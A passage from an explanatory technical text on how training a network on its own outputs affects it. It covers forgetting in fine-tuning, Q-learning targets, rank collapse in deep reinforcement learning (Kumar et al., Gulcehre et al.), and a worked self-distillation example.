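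Karan and colleagues prepared all the answers before training began, so a model does not need fresh data at every step to avoid most forgetting. This favours closeness to the original model as the explanation, but close data are not always enough, since fine-tuning on initial answers failed in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Differences in learning rate and in the number of answers per question may account for the conflicting results. Answers that are close to one model's starting weights can also be a poor match for another's. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on answers resampled for Olmo, it did much worse than with any of the other methods.

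### Learning from predicted rewards

Some forms of reinforcement learning train a network on its own predictions rather than on its own answers. In Q-learning, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward that an agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. The training target is

y = r + γ max Q_old(s′, a′),

where r is the reward that the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Q_old is an earlier version of the same network. Q-learning is therefore a chain of learners, but each target also contains some real data in the form of r.

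Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that networks trained on their own outputs gradually use fewer of their internal features. They measured the effective rank of the last hidden layer's features, which is the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the sum of all of them. In networks trained on recorded Atari games, it often fell to between 20 and 100, although the layer had 512 units. The agents' scores usually fell too. More training on the same data made the problem worse, and four times as much data did not prevent it.

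The control experiments suggest that the self-generated targets cause the collapse. In a simple maze-like task, the rank collapsed even when Kumar and colleagues gave the network new random weights in every round, so the collapse can occur without damage accumulating in the weights. The rank did not collapse when they trained the network on the total rewards that agents had actually received instead of its own predictions. Training on the correct values also left the rank much higher.

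Their theoretical explanation extends Mobahi and colleagues' analysis of self-distillation, in which each round multiplies a component with eigenvalue d by d/(d + c). In the simplest case, where every action leads back to the same situation, that component of Q follows

q_new = (d/(d + c))(r + γq_old).

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, the correct value is 100 for every component. The chain settles at about 9.1 for a component with eigenvalue 1 and 0.99 for one with eigenvalue 0.1. The stronger component ends up 9.2 times as large as the weaker one, compared with 1.8 times if the correct values were fitted once. The real rewards keep both components from shrinking to zero, as they would in repeated self-distillation, but the stronger component still dominates.

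In this account, the preference comes from the kernel and from stopping each round early, and the self-generated targets amplify it. Gradient descent's tendency towards low rank often helps in ordinary supervised learning, so a preference that is useful in one round of training can be harmful over many. Kumar and colleagues found that a penalty designed to prevent rank collapse improved performance on the recorded Atari games.

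In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), Gulcehre and colleagues later found that the link between rank and performance held only in restricted settings and disappeared when they varied training more widely. An agent's scores can therefore fall for reasons other than a loss of rank, even when the two happen together. They also concluded that self-generated targets alone could not explain the collapse in rank.
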